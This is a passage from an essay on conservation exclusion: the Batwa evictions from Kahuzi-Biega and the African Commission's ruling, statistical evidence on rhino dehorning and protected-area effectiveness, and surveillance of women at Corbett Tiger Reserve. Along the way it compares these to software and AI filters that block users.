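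Brockington and Igoe also suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that losing access to a protected area matters more in people's lives, and in their complaints, than physical removal. A family just outside a park can keep its house but lose its firewood, its wild food and the path to its fields, and nobody would record it as evicted. The gatherers at the invented gate are in the same position, and so are most people whom software turns away.

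### Kahuzi-Biega

The case with the fullest legal record is Kahuzi-Biega National Park, which protects eastern lowland gorillas in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Batwa, who traditionally lived by hunting and gathering, had been in its forests for centuries. Belgian administrators declared part of the area a reserve in 1937, but the Batwa stayed. A 1970 law made the reserve a national park and banned all human presence, and a 1975 law enlarged the park tenfold, to 600,000 hectares. The state expelled the Batwa without consulting or compensating them, and gave them no other land.

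In a complaint they later filed, the Batwa's representatives put the number expelled since 1970 at about 6,000 families. ABC News' *African Human Rights Commission condemns Indigenous groups' eviction to protect nature* reports that about 13,000 people were expelled after the 1975 expansion. The two figures are hard to reconcile.

Most Batwa ended up in makeshift settlements around the park. They went to court in the DRC, but two courts ruled that they had no jurisdiction. The Supreme Court had still not set a hearing date when two rights groups took the case to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights in 2015. The Commission monitors how states apply the African Charter, the continent's main human rights treaty.

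About 2,000 Batwa returned to the park before the Commission decided, after officials had repeatedly promised them land elsewhere and not provided it. From October 2018, the families rebuilt houses and churches in the park's highlands and prepared their old fields, according to Mongabay's *Park guardians or destroyers* (2025). Park guards and soldiers used force to remove them. A Minority Rights Group investigation cited by ABC News found that over three years this violence killed at least 20 people and displaced hundreds, and that at least 15 people were group raped. Minority Rights Group was not a neutral observer, because it had also brought the Batwa's case. But Mongabay separately reported that the national parks agency, ICCN, acknowledged nearly a dozen violent abuses while disputing other findings.

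In *Minority Rights Group Int v. Democratic Republic of Congo*, the Commission found that the DRC had violated the Batwa's rights to life, property, religion, culture and natural resources, among others. It reached the decision in 2022 but did not publish it until mid-2024, a delay that lawyers blamed on errors in the French text.

The decision cites Batwa witnesses who said that other communities still had farms and even villages in the park, sold its minerals, cattle and wood, and paid local taxes on them. One witness said that some of these people seemed to have an agreement with the park authorities. The Commission concluded that the state had discriminated against the Batwa by applying a general ban only to them.

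The Commission also said that a government should not create a park at the expense of the land's original occupants, especially indigenous ones, unless it can prove that their activities harm the nature it wants to protect. Any limit on their rights must be the least restrictive one possible. The Commission called fortress conservation without indigenous peoples' free and prior consent "no longer relevant". Where exclusion is necessary, it said, the state must study the effects on these peoples and remedy them.

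The decision's ecological reasoning is weaker than its legal reasoning. The DRC never replied, despite many reminders, so the Commission heard only the Batwa's side. It declared that their occupation had posed no danger to biodiversity, relying on a 2005 report by its own working group, which found that the Batwa traditionally did not hunt gorillas or cut down trees. That finding is weak evidence of how they would behave on returning, after more than forty years of poverty, to a forest whose wood had become valuable in nearby cities.

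The Commission made 19 requests. It asked the government to return the Batwa to their land and give them title to it, compensate them, apologise, pay them royalties from economic activity in the forest, and give them priority for jobs in the park. It also asked the government to remove all non-Batwa people from Batwa ancestral land within six months, on the grounds that they are damaging the forest. This would again exclude people as a class, based on evidence from the group that would benefit. Fergus O'Leary Simpson, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, told Mongabay that some of the non-Batwa people also consider themselves indigenous to the forest.

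The Commission cannot enforce its decisions. Amnesty International's *The African Commission sets a significant precedent for Indigenous Peoples' land rights* (2024) quotes an evicted Batwa person who hoped that this decision would not "stay as a dead leaf". The DRC's 2022 law on indigenous peoples' rights already covers some of the requests, but the government had not implemented the decision by November 2024, according to ESCR-Net (2024), a network of human rights organisations. The German state bank KfW, which helps fund the park, told Mongabay that it finances activities on the basis of applicable law and that the Commission had addressed its findings to the Congolese government.

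Renewed war has since made a safe return harder. allAfrica's *Parc National de Kahuzi-Biega* (June 2026) reported that Batwa still often had to leave the park after clashes with guards. Clayton's *The first people of the forest still hunted* (2026) describes rebel violence and displacement that have continued despite the legal victories.

### Forest loss after the return

In the *Declaration of the Batwa Indigenous People* (2024), the Batwa of Kahuzi-Biega say that their ancestors lived in harmony with the forest and protected it through traditional knowledge. To examine what happened after Batwa returned to the park in 2018, Simpson and his colleagues used satellite data to compare tree cover in three parts of it. They summarise their study in Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *The Relationship between an Indigenous Batwa Population and their Ancestral Forests*.

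The forest lost 1,602 hectares of tree cover between 2019 and 2022 in the area where Batwa groups settled and stayed. The area where they stayed for about a year lost 536 hectares, 466 of them in 2019, and the losses fell after they left. A control area to which no Batwa returned lost 22 hectares. Losses in all three areas had been fairly low until 2018.

Forest loss rose when the Batwa arrived and fell when they left, which is strong evidence against the idea that today's Batwa will protect the forest wherever they live in it. It doesn't show how much of the loss they caused, because the totals depend on the size of each area, the Batwa didn't settle in random places, and armed groups were also mobilising in the park at the time. In August 2019 armed Batwa attacked a patrol post, a guard died, and ICCN abandoned the post, which made it easier for everyone to take wood.

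The researchers also conducted more than 200 interviews in and around the park, and found that some Batwa chiefs sold neighbouring communities access to it. Traders carried out planks and charcoal for Goma and Bukavu, and soldiers, rebels and customary authorities extorted taxes along the way. Simpson and colleagues describe the Batwa as a relatively minor actor in this trade. The satellite figures measure hectares, so they can't show what share of the 2,000 returners took part. The evidence supports a complaint against certain chiefs better than one against the Batwa as a group.

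The exclusion may have contributed to the damage. One person who uses the forest told Mongabay that people cut trees for charcoal and hunted in the park because they had no other way to feed their families. If expulsion left people with few other ways to live, it made harm more common among them, and officials could then cite that harm as a reason to keep them out.

The government had created the park to protect gorillas. Simpson and his colleagues compared old wildlife surveys with the dates of the evictions and other events. Gorilla numbers in the highlands had changed "independently from the presence (or absence) of the Batwa", according to Focusing on Wildlife's *Armed conflict, not Batwa people, at heart of Grauer's gorillas' past decline*, and had followed the region's wars more closely. The surveys therefore show no benefit to the gorillas from the eviction, though further loss of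 forest could still harm them.

Later trends are hard to judge because insecurity stopped monitoring in the park for two years. After monitoring resumed, RFI's *Est de la RDC* (2026) reported that the park had lost about 100 hectares of forest in the first quarter of 2026.

### The case for guarded reserves

Conservationists have good reasons to want guards. Attackers killed about 50 park rangers worldwide in 2018. Rebel groups use the forest in Kahuzi-Biega as a base for poaching and mining, and local people help them, sometimes because they are forced to, according to allAfrica. Emmanuel Bahati Lukoo, a ranger there, argues in allAfrica's *Protecting the Congo's Forests Means Protecting People's Lives* (2026) that people on the front line of this work deserve more recognition.

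Strict exclusion has also helped some species. Brockington and Igoe accept that black and white rhinos recovered after conservationists fenced them in and kept people away, though statistical comparison is needed to tell whether enforcement generally reduces poaching. They add that conservation that provoked no protest would probably not be doing its job, since making room for nature usually means restricting somebody. Some biologists think their critics have gone too far. John Terborgh complained that at the World Parks Congress in Durban in 2003, sessions on poverty, social injustice and indigenous rights had drowned out discussion of protecting other species.

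The danger from armed gangs justifies armed patrols against them, and protecting a very rare species may justify closing part of a reserve to everyone. Neither explains why a state would expel one community and leave others inside. Land can also stay protected after it is given back. Brockington and Igoe cite eight South African cases in which evicted communities regained land inside reserves, and in all eight the communities chose to lease it back to the conservation authorities and share the income.

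### What WWF knew

Conservation charities seldom evict anyone themselves, because only governments have the legal power to do it. But charities may pay for a park, train its guards or manage it once the people have gone. Brockington and Igoe argue that this arrangement lets the charities plausibly deny responsibility. When the African Parks Foundation agreed to run Nechisar National Park in Ethiopia, its chairman, Paul van Vlissingen, didn't want to be involved in resettling the residents, so he added a clause to the contract saying the foundation would take over only after they had been resettled.

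WWF, one of the world's largest conservation charities, faced a similar question about its responsibility for other people's actions. In 2019 BuzzFeed News reported that WWF had funded and equipped guards accused of torturing and killing people in Asia and Africa. An independent panel commissioned by WWF and chaired by Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, reported in November 2020.

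The panel found no evidence that WWF staff had directed, encouraged or taken part in abuses. But it found that WWF had known about allegations in several countries and had kept supporting the guards without consistently following up on the allegations. In some places, local people had no effective way to complain to WWF. WWF already had a policy on indigenous peoples' rights, adopted in 1996.

The organisation disapproved of abuse, had reports of it, and continued the work, which fits neither honest error nor deliberate misuse. A charity that needs a government's permission to operate has an obvious reason not to press that government about its guards. Better detection of poachers would not have changed this, because the failure was in how the organisation responded to the reports.

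### What carries over to software

A reserve's history directly affects whom its cameras and drones shut out. If the state has already declared the residents trespassers, software that recognises people more accurately will enforce that decision more thoroughly. The comparison is looser for a fraud check or an AI model's filter, because neither controls access to land.

Automated systems still share some features with the reserves. A filter that blocks a whole subject treats interest in it as a sign of bad intent, much as guards treated being in a forest as a sign of poaching. Designers can overlook legitimate users when the design data has no category for them, as colonial officials overlooked people who did not farm. Once those users are shut out, they no longer appear in the records, and their absence may look like proof that nobody needed access. Responsibility can also be split among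 the company that trains a model, the business that sells a product built on it, and the regulator that demands caution.

No treaty applies the Commission's test to a software filter, but the operator could adopt it. The operator would then have to show that the people it blocks do harm, and that no narrower measure would prevent that harm.

Being evicted from a reserve differs greatly from being refused by an AI model. The Batwa had lived in their forest for centuries before the state made it a reserve, and the Commission treated that history as ownership. A biologist has no comparable claim to a company's AI model, and the company did not conquer her country. When the model refuses her question, she does not lose her home, and she can often ask a colleague or use another model. The company can loosen its filter in a day, but the Batwa cannot recover the decades in which their elders had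 no forest where they could teach the young. Benefit claimants are somewhat closer to the Batwa, because they may have a legal right to the money and may lose their homes without it.

Software can still be harder to challenge. The Batwa knew who had expelled them, and they knew one another, so they could bring a case together. People blocked by a filter are mostly strangers to one another, and many will never learn that it also blocks others like them.

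## Statistical comparisons: whether exclusion protected wildlife

A guarded reserve may be full of animals because of its guards, or because it lies on steep, remote land that nobody wanted to farm. Counting the animals can't show which, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened on the same land without protection. Governments don't place parks at random, so researchers compare parks with similar unprotected places, or compare the same place before and after a sudden change in protection.

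### Rhinos around Kruger

The number of rhinos in and around Kruger National Park, in South Africa and neighbouring Mozambique, fell from over 10,000 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2023, according to Kuiper's *Dehorning rhinos tips the balance against poaching*. To find out which defences worked, Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching*, collected data from 11 reserves in the area for 2017 to 2023. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos in those years, about 6.5 percent of the population annually. The reserves spent about $74 million on protection in the first five years, or $3,120 per rhino per year. Most of the money went on rangers, tracking dogs, access controls and detection cameras. These contributed to more than 700 arrests, but the researchers found no statistical evidence that any of them reduced poaching.

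Dehorning rhinos did reduce poaching. Veterinary teams sedated 2,284 rhinos in eight reserves and removed their horns with a chainsaw, which is painless if the cut is above the growth plate. Poaching fell by about 78 percent, for 1.2 percent of the budget. Dehorning works by lowering the reward for poaching, so nobody has to judge whether a stranger is a poacher.

Two statistical models support this result. The first compared each reserve's quarterly poaching rate with how intensively the reserve used each of 11 measures, adjusting for lasting differences between reserves and for variation from year to year. It estimated that dehorning every rhino in a reserve cut poaching by 75 percent, with a 95 percent credible interval (the range that very probably contains the true effect) of 57 to 87 percent. For each of the other ten measures, the interval included zero.

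The second model used the timing of dehorning at seven reserves that each dehorned nearly all their rhinos within a month or two: two in early 2019, two in late 2019 and three in mid-2022. Using regression discontinuity in time, the researchers fitted one trend to the quarters before each operation and another to the quarters after it, and looked for a sudden break between them. This gave the estimate of 78 percent, with an interval of 38 to 92 percent. A gang leader's arrest might explain a sudden fall in poaching on one date, but it could hardly explain falls on several. None of the other measures changed abruptly at the time of dehorning.

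The finding on rangers, dogs and cameras is much less certain. Kuiper and colleagues accept that all their intervals included a useful effect as well as zero. The reserves had introduced these measures at overlapping times, so there was no clear start date to test. More than 500 rangers were on duty at any time and there was no unguarded reserve for comparison, so the researchers could see only whether somewhat more patrolling went with somewhat less poaching. Managers may also have sent extra rangers where poaching was worst, which would hide any benefit.

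Jasper Eikelboom, a wildlife ecologist at Wageningen University, raised the problem of continuous patrols in Science News' *Preemptively cutting rhinos' horns cuts poaching*. He still called the benefit of dehorning striking, but he pointed out that poachers could always choose a rhino with its horn intact. If nearly every rhino in southern Africa lost its horn, he said, poachers might go back to killing as many as before for the stumps. Kuiper and colleagues also expect that poaching for stumps would have continued without patrols, so their study doesn't show that a reserve could do without guards.

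The study suggests why so many arrests might deter so few people. Poverty supplies new recruits, courts often let offenders go, and corrupt staff tell the gangs where the cameras are. The reserves dismissed 129 employees after they failed lie-detector tests. Poachers with informants can avoid the cameras, so corruption may leave a surveillance system catching the wrong people, such as firewood gatherers who have no informant. The study counted arrests and poachers' intrusions, but not the harmless people whom the dogs and cameras stopped.

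### Where the poachers went

Dehorning had limits in Kruger. Poachers killed 111 dehorned rhinos during the study, 107 of them in Kruger in 2022 and 2023. Dehorning leaves a stump of 5 to 15 centimetres, and the horn grows back, so it must be repeated about every 18 months. In those years, only about half of Kruger's rhinos had been dehorned within the previous 18 months, and poachers there killed horned and dehorned rhinos at similar rates. Even so, the park's overall poaching rate fell from 7.5 to 3.4 percent. According to the University of Oxford's *Study finds dehorning rhinos drastically reduces poaching*, evidence from 2024 and 2025 suggests that poaching for stumps and regrown horn is a growing problem.

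Poachers can also go elsewhere. Kuiper and colleagues found that poaching fell across the 11 reserves as a whole, so gangs had not simply moved between them. But they mention some evidence of a shift to Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park, South Africa's second-largest rhino stronghold, where the animals still had their horns. That park began its own mass dehorning in April 2024. SAnews' *Poaching declines by 16%* (2026) reports that the park's losses then fell from 198 rhinos in 2024 to 63 in 2025, while Kruger's rose from 88 to 175. Carnie's *Rhino killers shift their sights back to Kruger National Park* (2026) cites conservation sources who said the poachers had dispersed because conditions in Hluhluwe-iMfolozi had become less favourable to them.

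If displacement explains the whole rise in Kruger, 87 of the 135 killings avoided in Hluhluwe-iMfolozi happened in Kruger instead. The share of harm prevented rather than displaced, q in the threshold formula, would be about 36 percent. This estimate is rough because some of the rise in Kruger may have had other causes. In Hluhluwe-iMfolozi, the government credits new cameras and sensors, lie-detector tests for staff, and cooperation with private owners as well as dehorning, so surveillance may have helped more there than the regression implies.

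Killings in Kruger have since fallen slightly, from 123 in the first eight months of 2025 to 114 in the same months of 2026 (Bega, 2026, *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025*). Donovan Jooste of African Parks, a charity that manages reserves in 13 countries, said the contrast between the two parks showed how quickly criminal networks exploit weaknesses (Ncube, 2026, *S. Africa's rhino conservation gains highlight need for sustained protection, says expert*). An evaluation of a single reserve would count every poacher who left as a success, even those who moved to another reserve.

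### Who controls the land

All 11 reserves had rangers and outer fences, so the rhino study can't show how a reserve would do if local people ran it. *Is it just conservation?* (Dawson, Coolsaet and colleagues, 2024) approached that question using 648 published case studies of conservation at particular sites, ranked by how much control local people had.

The scale has six steps. On the lowest, managers treat local people as a threat and keep them away. Officials in Bangalore, for example, fenced off Agara Lake to keep out the farmers and fishers who had managed it, and much of its wildlife suffered. "Consultees" receive information or compensation but decide nothing, and "stakeholders" are one interested party among many. "Partners" have roughly equal influence with a government or charity. On the fifth step, local people have primary control under some outside rules, and on the sixth they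 govern the area themselves.

Of the 648 studies, 212 reported ecological results. Dawson and colleagues excluded 42 of these because a funder or lead author had ties to the organisation running the project. In the excluded studies, 62 percent of results were positive and 2 percent negative. The table gives the results for the remaining 170.

| Role of local people | Cases | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
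|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 20 | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Primary control | 27 | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Partners | 39 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| Stakeholders | 40 | 18% | 48% | 35% |
| Consultees | 36 | 25% | 31% | 44% |
| Excluded | 8 | 25% | 38% | 38% |

Results improve sharply between stakeholders and partners. Below partnership, involving people a little seems to have done no more for nature than excluding them. In a regression, the top three roles also had significantly better results than exclusion, while the other two did not differ significantly from it.

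However, the comparison with exclusion rests on eight cases, of which two went well, three had mixed results and three went badly. The regression coefficient for partners implies odds of a better result about 7.5 times those under exclusion, but the standard error gives a range of about 1.5 to 37 times.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Dawson and colleagues searched English-language journals, and researchers may be more likely to write about a community that has looked after its forest than about one that sold the timber. The review also included only studies of deliberate conservation efforts, which ruled out communities that controlled their land but never tried to conserve it, while failed state reserves could still qualify. Eleven of the 20 autonomous cases were traditions that had lasted for generations, and ten of those had positive results, but traditions that failed long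 ago could not be studied.

In 42 percent of the cases, the evidence was also indirect, consisting of people's behaviour or their perceptions of nature rather than direct measurements of habitats or species. Communities may also keep control mainly where outsiders don't want the land, in which case its remoteness protects the forest. The review is good evidence that local control and healthy ecosystems often go together, but weaker evidence that handing over a particular reserve would improve it. Dawson and colleagues warn against rapid switches that ignore local conditions.

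### Forest loss under strict and looser rules

Matching deals with part of this problem by pairing each patch of protected forest with an unprotected patch of similar slope, rainfall and distance from a city, and comparing how much forest each lost. *Earth observation and causal inference in assessing protected area effectiveness* (Papunen, Maeda and Eklund, 2026) reviewed 275 analyses of protected areas that used satellite or aerial data and a method for isolating cause and effect. About 80 percent relied on matching alone. Most found that protection helped, though the size of the effect varied and some reserves failed. One of the studies it describes, a global analysis by Yang and colleagues, estimated that 71 percent of protected areas prevent some forest loss but that together they prevent only 30 percent of it.

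Regional averages can hide opposite results in individual countries. Across Southeast Asia, forest loss was three times lower inside protected areas than in matched areas outside them, but in the Philippines it was three times higher inside, according to *Southeast Asian protected areas are effective in conserving forest cover*.

*Socio-economic and environmental trade-offs in Amazonian protected areas and Indigenous territories* (den Braber, Oldekop and Devenish, 2024) compared kinds of protection in the Brazilian Amazon by matching census districts that gained protection after 2000 with similar unprotected ones. By 2010, strict reserves, which restrict the use of natural resources, had lost 54 percent less forest than their matches. Reserves that allow sustainable use had lost 47 percent less, and Indigenous territories 69 percent less. Indigenous territories also have boundaries, but their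 residents have permanent rights to the land inside.

The benefit also depended on who would otherwise have used the land. Compared with districts of very small farms, sustainable-use reserves saved less than 2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They saved far more when the alternative was large farms. A policy of keeping smallholders out would therefore have targeted people who added little to the damage.

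Other research supports strict rules. In the same region, *Forest conservation in Indigenous territories and protected areas in the Brazilian Amazon* reports that forest loss fell by 48 percent after strict reserves were created, but by only 11 percent after sustainable-use reserves were. *Land tenure drives Brazil’s deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts* compared many regions and periods, and found that strict protection significantly reduced deforestation in 88 percent of them and sustainable-use protection in 76 percent. The effects of Indigenous and community ownership were ambiguous. *Potential of different area-based governance mechanisms for achieving Global Biodiversity Framework goals* reports that Indigenous lands in the Peruvian Amazon avoided 21 percent of the expected forest loss between 2005 and 2021, less than protected areas did. Yang and colleagues also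 found that stricter areas did better worldwide.

But strictness doesn't always help. *Effect of reserve protection level and governance on tree cover loss* reports that Tasmanian reserves permitting several uses avoided about as much tree loss as strict ones. Nelson and Chomitz, as summarised by Papunen and colleagues, found that mixed-use tropical reserves were generally at least as good as strict ones at reducing forest fires.

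Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The international classification of protected areas runs from category I, the strictest, to category VI. Den Braber and colleagues count categories I to IV as strict, but most of the comparisons that Papunen and colleagues reviewed include only I and II. "Strict" also describes the rules on paper. People legally live inside some of Brazil's strict reserves, so good results for strict reserves are not evidence that expelling those people would have helped.

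Over half of the 275 analyses used avoided deforestation as their outcome, and only one measured how intact an area's biodiversity was. Hunters can kill every large animal in a forest without felling a tree, and the reserve would still look successful in satellite data. Measures of deforestation also leave out degradation, which thins a forest without clearing it. Schleicher, Peres and colleagues (2017), in *Conservation performance of different conservation governance regimes in the Peruvian Amazon*, point out that degradation affects a larger area than deforestation does. Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, such as a local chief's willingness to sell timber, and Papunen and colleagues found that only a minority of researchers ran sensitivity tests on their results.

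### Parks and poverty

Even if exclusion protects a forest, it may make the people outside it poorer. Brockington and Wilkie (2015) had taken opposite sides in this dispute before reviewing it together in *Protected areas and poverty*. Wilkie, who works for the Wildlife Conservation Society, and his colleagues had argued that there was little evidence that parks harmed local people. Brockington had co-written the survey of evictions from 184 protected areas. Their review concludes that some parks have caused poverty by cutting people off from land, while others have improved livelihoods or protected residents' land from companies and the state. In one case, removing people left them more equal and better off.

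Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Case studies describe the people who lost access but can't show how common their experience is. Regional statistics cover many parks but average those people together with everyone else. In Costa Rica, for instance, Ferraro and Hanauer found that tourism explained most of the fall in poverty around parks. Gains by hotel owners could produce that result even if displaced farmers were earning less.

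Both kinds of evidence have since grown, and they still conflict. Dawson and colleagues had 30 cases that reported how people fared after being excluded. The outcomes were negative in 70 percent of them and positive in none. Yet in the Amazon, den Braber and colleagues found that average household income grew 59 percent more in districts with new strict reserves than in matched districts. Their averages cover everyone living in a district, including people near a reserve but outside it, and would no longer include a family that moved away. Indigenous territories, where people had the right to stay on the land, had saved the most forest, but income there grew 25 percent less than in matched districts.

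The gain from exclusion can be modest, as it was in Ethiopia. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* reports that strictly protected areas reduced forest loss by 25 percent relative to matched land, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. Whether that justifies a family's loss of grazing depends partly on what the family receives in return, and Brockington and Wilkie note that people who lose access without losing their homes are less likely to receive appropriate compensation.

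### Whether exclusion was necessary

A government defending a closed reserve has to show, among other things, that closure reduces the harm. The matched studies usually support this for forest clearance, although the effect may be small and some of the clearing may move to neighboring land. For rhino poaching, the Kruger data neither establish nor rule out a benefit from additional guards and access controls.

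The other is that no less exclusionary measure would have worked as well, which is close to the test that the African Commission applied to Kahuzi-Biega. Comparing a strict reserve with unprotected land can't show this, because doing nothing is rarely the only alternative. In den Braber and colleagues' data, strict reserves did better than sustainable-use ones by only seven percentage points. That gap may not measure the effect of strictness, since each kind of reserve had its own matched controls. The other Amazon study found a gap of 37 points, which is much stronger evidence for strict rules.

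Around Kruger, the alternative was dehorning rhinos, which didn't require stopping anyone at a gate. The evidence for dehorning was better than the evidence for patrols. But dehorning was used in addition to patrols, and most species that poachers hunt have no horn that a vet can remove.

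## Fieldwork: cameras, drones and tracking software in reserves

Reserves seldom record the harmless people their guards and cameras stop, so researchers have to ask people who live nearby. Trishant Simlai, then a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, did this at Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India. He did fieldwork in 21 villages between October 2018 and December 2019, according to ETV Bharat, and interviewed 270 people, many of them women. He and his colleagues published the findings on women in *The Gendered Forest* (2024).

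### Women and drones at Corbett

Women from these villages have a legal right to gather firewood and grass in parts of the forest. According to a University of Cambridge summary, Simlai found that rangers flew drones over the women to frighten them away. Dawn's *Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India* reports that on several occasions the women dropped their firewood and ran for cover.

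Many women also spend long hours in the forest to get away from men, because domestic violence and alcoholism are widespread in the area. *Negotiating The Gaze* (Simlai, 2019) describes two women collecting firewood. One said, "He hit me last night," and the other told her to be quiet because there was a camera nearby.

The women sing to let tigers and elephants know they are coming, so being quiet in the forest is dangerous. They told Simlai that they sing and talk more softly near cameras because they don't know who might be watching or listening. Some go deeper into the forest to avoid the cameras. One woman quoted in NDTV's *Wildlife Cameras Surveil Women Without Consent In Corbett National Park* (2024) said the dense vegetation there made them more likely to run into elephants. A tiger later killed one of the women Simlai had interviewed, but one death can't show whether the cameras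 made attacks more common. That would take attack records from before and after the cameras arrived.

In 2017 a camera photographed an autistic woman relieving herself in the forest. She was a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy. Forest staff shared the picture in local WhatsApp and Facebook groups. People from her village destroyed nearby cameras and threatened to burn down a forest station, according to The Free Press Journal's *Uttrakhand*.

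Most of what Simlai describes is deliberate misuse by people, and none of it was an automated decision. Rangers chose to fly drones at women, and staff chose to share the photograph. The women's silence is a partial exception, because a camera installed only to count tigers could also have silenced them.

### What the technology added

Forest staff could intimidate villagers long before they had drones. Simlai told Mongabay India that as a young researcher he had seen staff stop women on their way into the forest and take their sickles by force. A ranger who does that has to face the women, but with a drone he can chase them from a distance without their knowing who is flying it. A camera can monitor a path all day, and staff can copy its pictures. Simlai said that across India even the most junior forest staff have access to these pictures, and that many of these staff are on good terms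 with the village men.

Much of the effect depended on what people believed the machines could do. Staff sometimes told villagers that the cameras could "watch and hear everything". Drone operators falsely said their drones could recognise faces and were linked to people's identity cards. Some staff told Simlai the aim was to create an "atmosphere of terror", Mongabay India reports. The operators made these claims in villages of marginalised communities, where they arrived unannounced. In villages of privileged castes, they first asked the headman for permission and advice on where to fly. A need to track animals would hardly explain why they treated the villages differently.

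The cameras also let officials judge people they had not met. Simlai watched an officer pause at a picture of two men from a marginalised community and call them criminals because of how they were dressed. But staff told him that the forest department had hired the men to dig a canal. With enough pictures, an officer can seem to know an area without visiting it. Rajiv Bhartari, a former director of the reserve, said one of his biggest challenges was getting officers to go out on foot and talk to people.

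Some village men approved of the cameras because the women now spent less time in the forest and came home sooner, so the exclusion also suited people for reasons unrelated to tigers.

### The officials' reply and the court case

Saket Badola, the reserve's director, called the allegations "absurd" in The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women*. He said the drones were mainly for rescues and tracking animals, and villagers had made no such complaint since the first cameras arrived in 2006. Bhartari didn't think anyone had set up a camera to restrict people, but he said misuse was always possible and urged officials to look into the findings. The forest department put Badola in charge of the inquiry it opened into his own reserve.

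The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing happened. The department regards some of the villages as illegal encroachments, and Simlai said that if a woman complained, the department would first ask what she was doing in the forest. R.K. Mishra, the state's chief wildlife warden, responded similarly, telling The Free Press Journal that people were not allowed where the cameras stood and that officials were investigating how the women had got there. Mishra and Simlai may both be right if they were talking about different cameras. Mongabay (2024) reports that the women are allowed into only some areas on the edge of the forest, and the department has cameras both in the core of the reserve and in buffer zones where some human activity is legal.

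Mishra also accused Simlai of breaking a condition of his research permit by not sharing sensitive findings. Simlai replied that the permit was for a separate study of forest staff, and that he didn't need one to interview villagers outside the reserve. He also thinks the press sensationalised his work. He never used the word "spy", and he doesn't claim that the state ordered anyone to watch women.

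His fieldwork is good evidence of how the harm came about and what it was like for the women. The most convincing parts are what he saw himself and what forest staff told him about their own motives, since the staff had little reason to invent an account that made them look bad. But the interviews can't show what share of rangers flew drones at women, or how many women stopped gathering wood, because the people interviewed weren't a random sample. They also can't show how common such misuse is in other reserves.

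Simlai then asked the Supreme Court of India to have an expert committee write national guidelines for surveillance technology in forests. According to Shrivastava's *Wildlife Surveillance & Tribal Privacy* (2026), his petition argued that the official guidelines cover wildlife monitoring but not notice, consent or the handling of people's pictures. At the hearing on 20 March 2026, Justice Joymalya Bagchi said that forest guards could not do the work alone and needed technology, including drones if necessary. The court closed the case that day without deciding whether the surveillance had violated anyone's rights. Its order in *Trishant Tapankumar Simlai versus State of Uttrakhand & Ors* (2026) says that Simlai had not yet approached the authorities with suggestions and leaves him free to do so. One of his lawyers had told the judges that he had already written and received no reply.

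### How often wildlife cameras photograph people

A survey gives a better idea of how common the underlying situation is. For *Human Bycatch*, Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams (2018) emailed researchers who had published studies using wildlife cameras and asked about their most recent project. They received 235 replies, from about a quarter of those contacted, covering projects in 65 countries.

About 90 percent of the projects had photographed at least one person, although 92 percent had not set out to. In about half of the projects, people appeared in fewer than 1 percent of the pictures or in none.

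Half of the researchers had a picture of someone they thought was breaking the law, and a third had one of something private. Of the 235, 104 had used pictures of apparent lawbreaking to help manage the area. Some shared them with the police or park staff, as the survey team explains in The Conversation. About 8 percent had tried to protect the people in such pictures, or the project itself, when using them, for example by reporting the pictures only after the project ended. Only 27 percent had decided in advance what to do with pictures of people. A camera meant for animals can therefore become a tool for policing people even if nobody means any harm, because somebody finds the pictures useful.

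The researchers judged what was illegal, and their categories could be broad. Sandbrook and colleagues mention a project in a Sumatran national park that classed people collecting forest produce as "illegal human presence", along with armed poachers. A picture can also harm people who are not in it. In Kyrgyzstan, a camera belonging to the Snow Leopard Trust, a conservation charity, photographed someone carrying a gun where hunting was banned. The law required the charity to hand over the picture, and the whole community lost its annual conservation bonus.

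Three-quarters of the researchers said someone had interfered with their cameras. About two-thirds thought people feared what might happen to the pictures, and more than half suspected thieves who wanted to sell or reuse the equipment. Yet only 2.7 percent had received an official complaint, which is another reason not to read much into the lack of complaints at Corbett. Several researchers said people who objected to the cameras had retaliated by killing wildlife.

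The survey did not include the people in the pictures, and it reached few rangers, who may be more likely than researchers to photograph people on purpose. Researchers who had trouble with local people may also have been more likely to reply. In a later survey by Franchini, Rullman and Claramunt-López (2022), many camera users knew little about the legal implications of photographing people, and most of those who did know had taken no specific action.

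### From alerts to courtrooms

An ordinary wildlife camera stores its pictures until someone collects them, so a gatherer has usually gone home before anyone sees the pictures. TrailGuard AI, which is used in Indian tiger reserves, sends alerts immediately by mobile network, long-range radio or satellite. Its makers first designed it to detect poachers, and according to RESOLVE it can be turned into a wildlife detector "simply by updating the AI model". Another update could presumably change it back, and villagers who had agreed to a camera for tigers would not be able to tell by looking at it.

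EarthRanger, a widely used platform, combines such alerts with data from cameras, animals' GPS collars and other sensors, rangers' radios, vehicles, aircraft and patrol logs, and shows it all on one live map. If a sensor detects a person near a river, the software raises an alert, a manager sees on the map which patrol is closest and sends it there, and the patrol logs the time, the place and what it found. An add-on called EcoScope can later turn these records into maps of where incidents cluster.

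Prosecutors in Ugandan poaching trials have used GPS coordinates from EarthRanger to show that a suspect was at the place and time stated in the charge, according to a 2026 investigation by ZAM Magazine, supported by the Pulitzer Center. Uganda has brought more than 2,500 poaching cases since May 2017 and obtained at least 600 convictions. Some of the other cases may still be open, and some guilty people go free, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure wrongful arrests.

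A location record can show that a person was inside a park, but not what she was doing there. It can also help a defendant. Charles Oyaka, 20, lives in a village bordering Murchison Falls National Park. He says he was grazing cattle on his family's land in December 2025 when three rangers arrested him for encroaching on the park. He says he was beaten at a ranger post and again before the rangers took him to the police. A court released him for lack of evidence, but his father says a clerk held back the release papers until he paid a bribe of about $135. An accurate record of where the rangers found Oyaka could have settled which side of the boundary he was on, if his defence had been able to obtain it. His family is now afraid to work in their garden in case rangers think they are entering the park.

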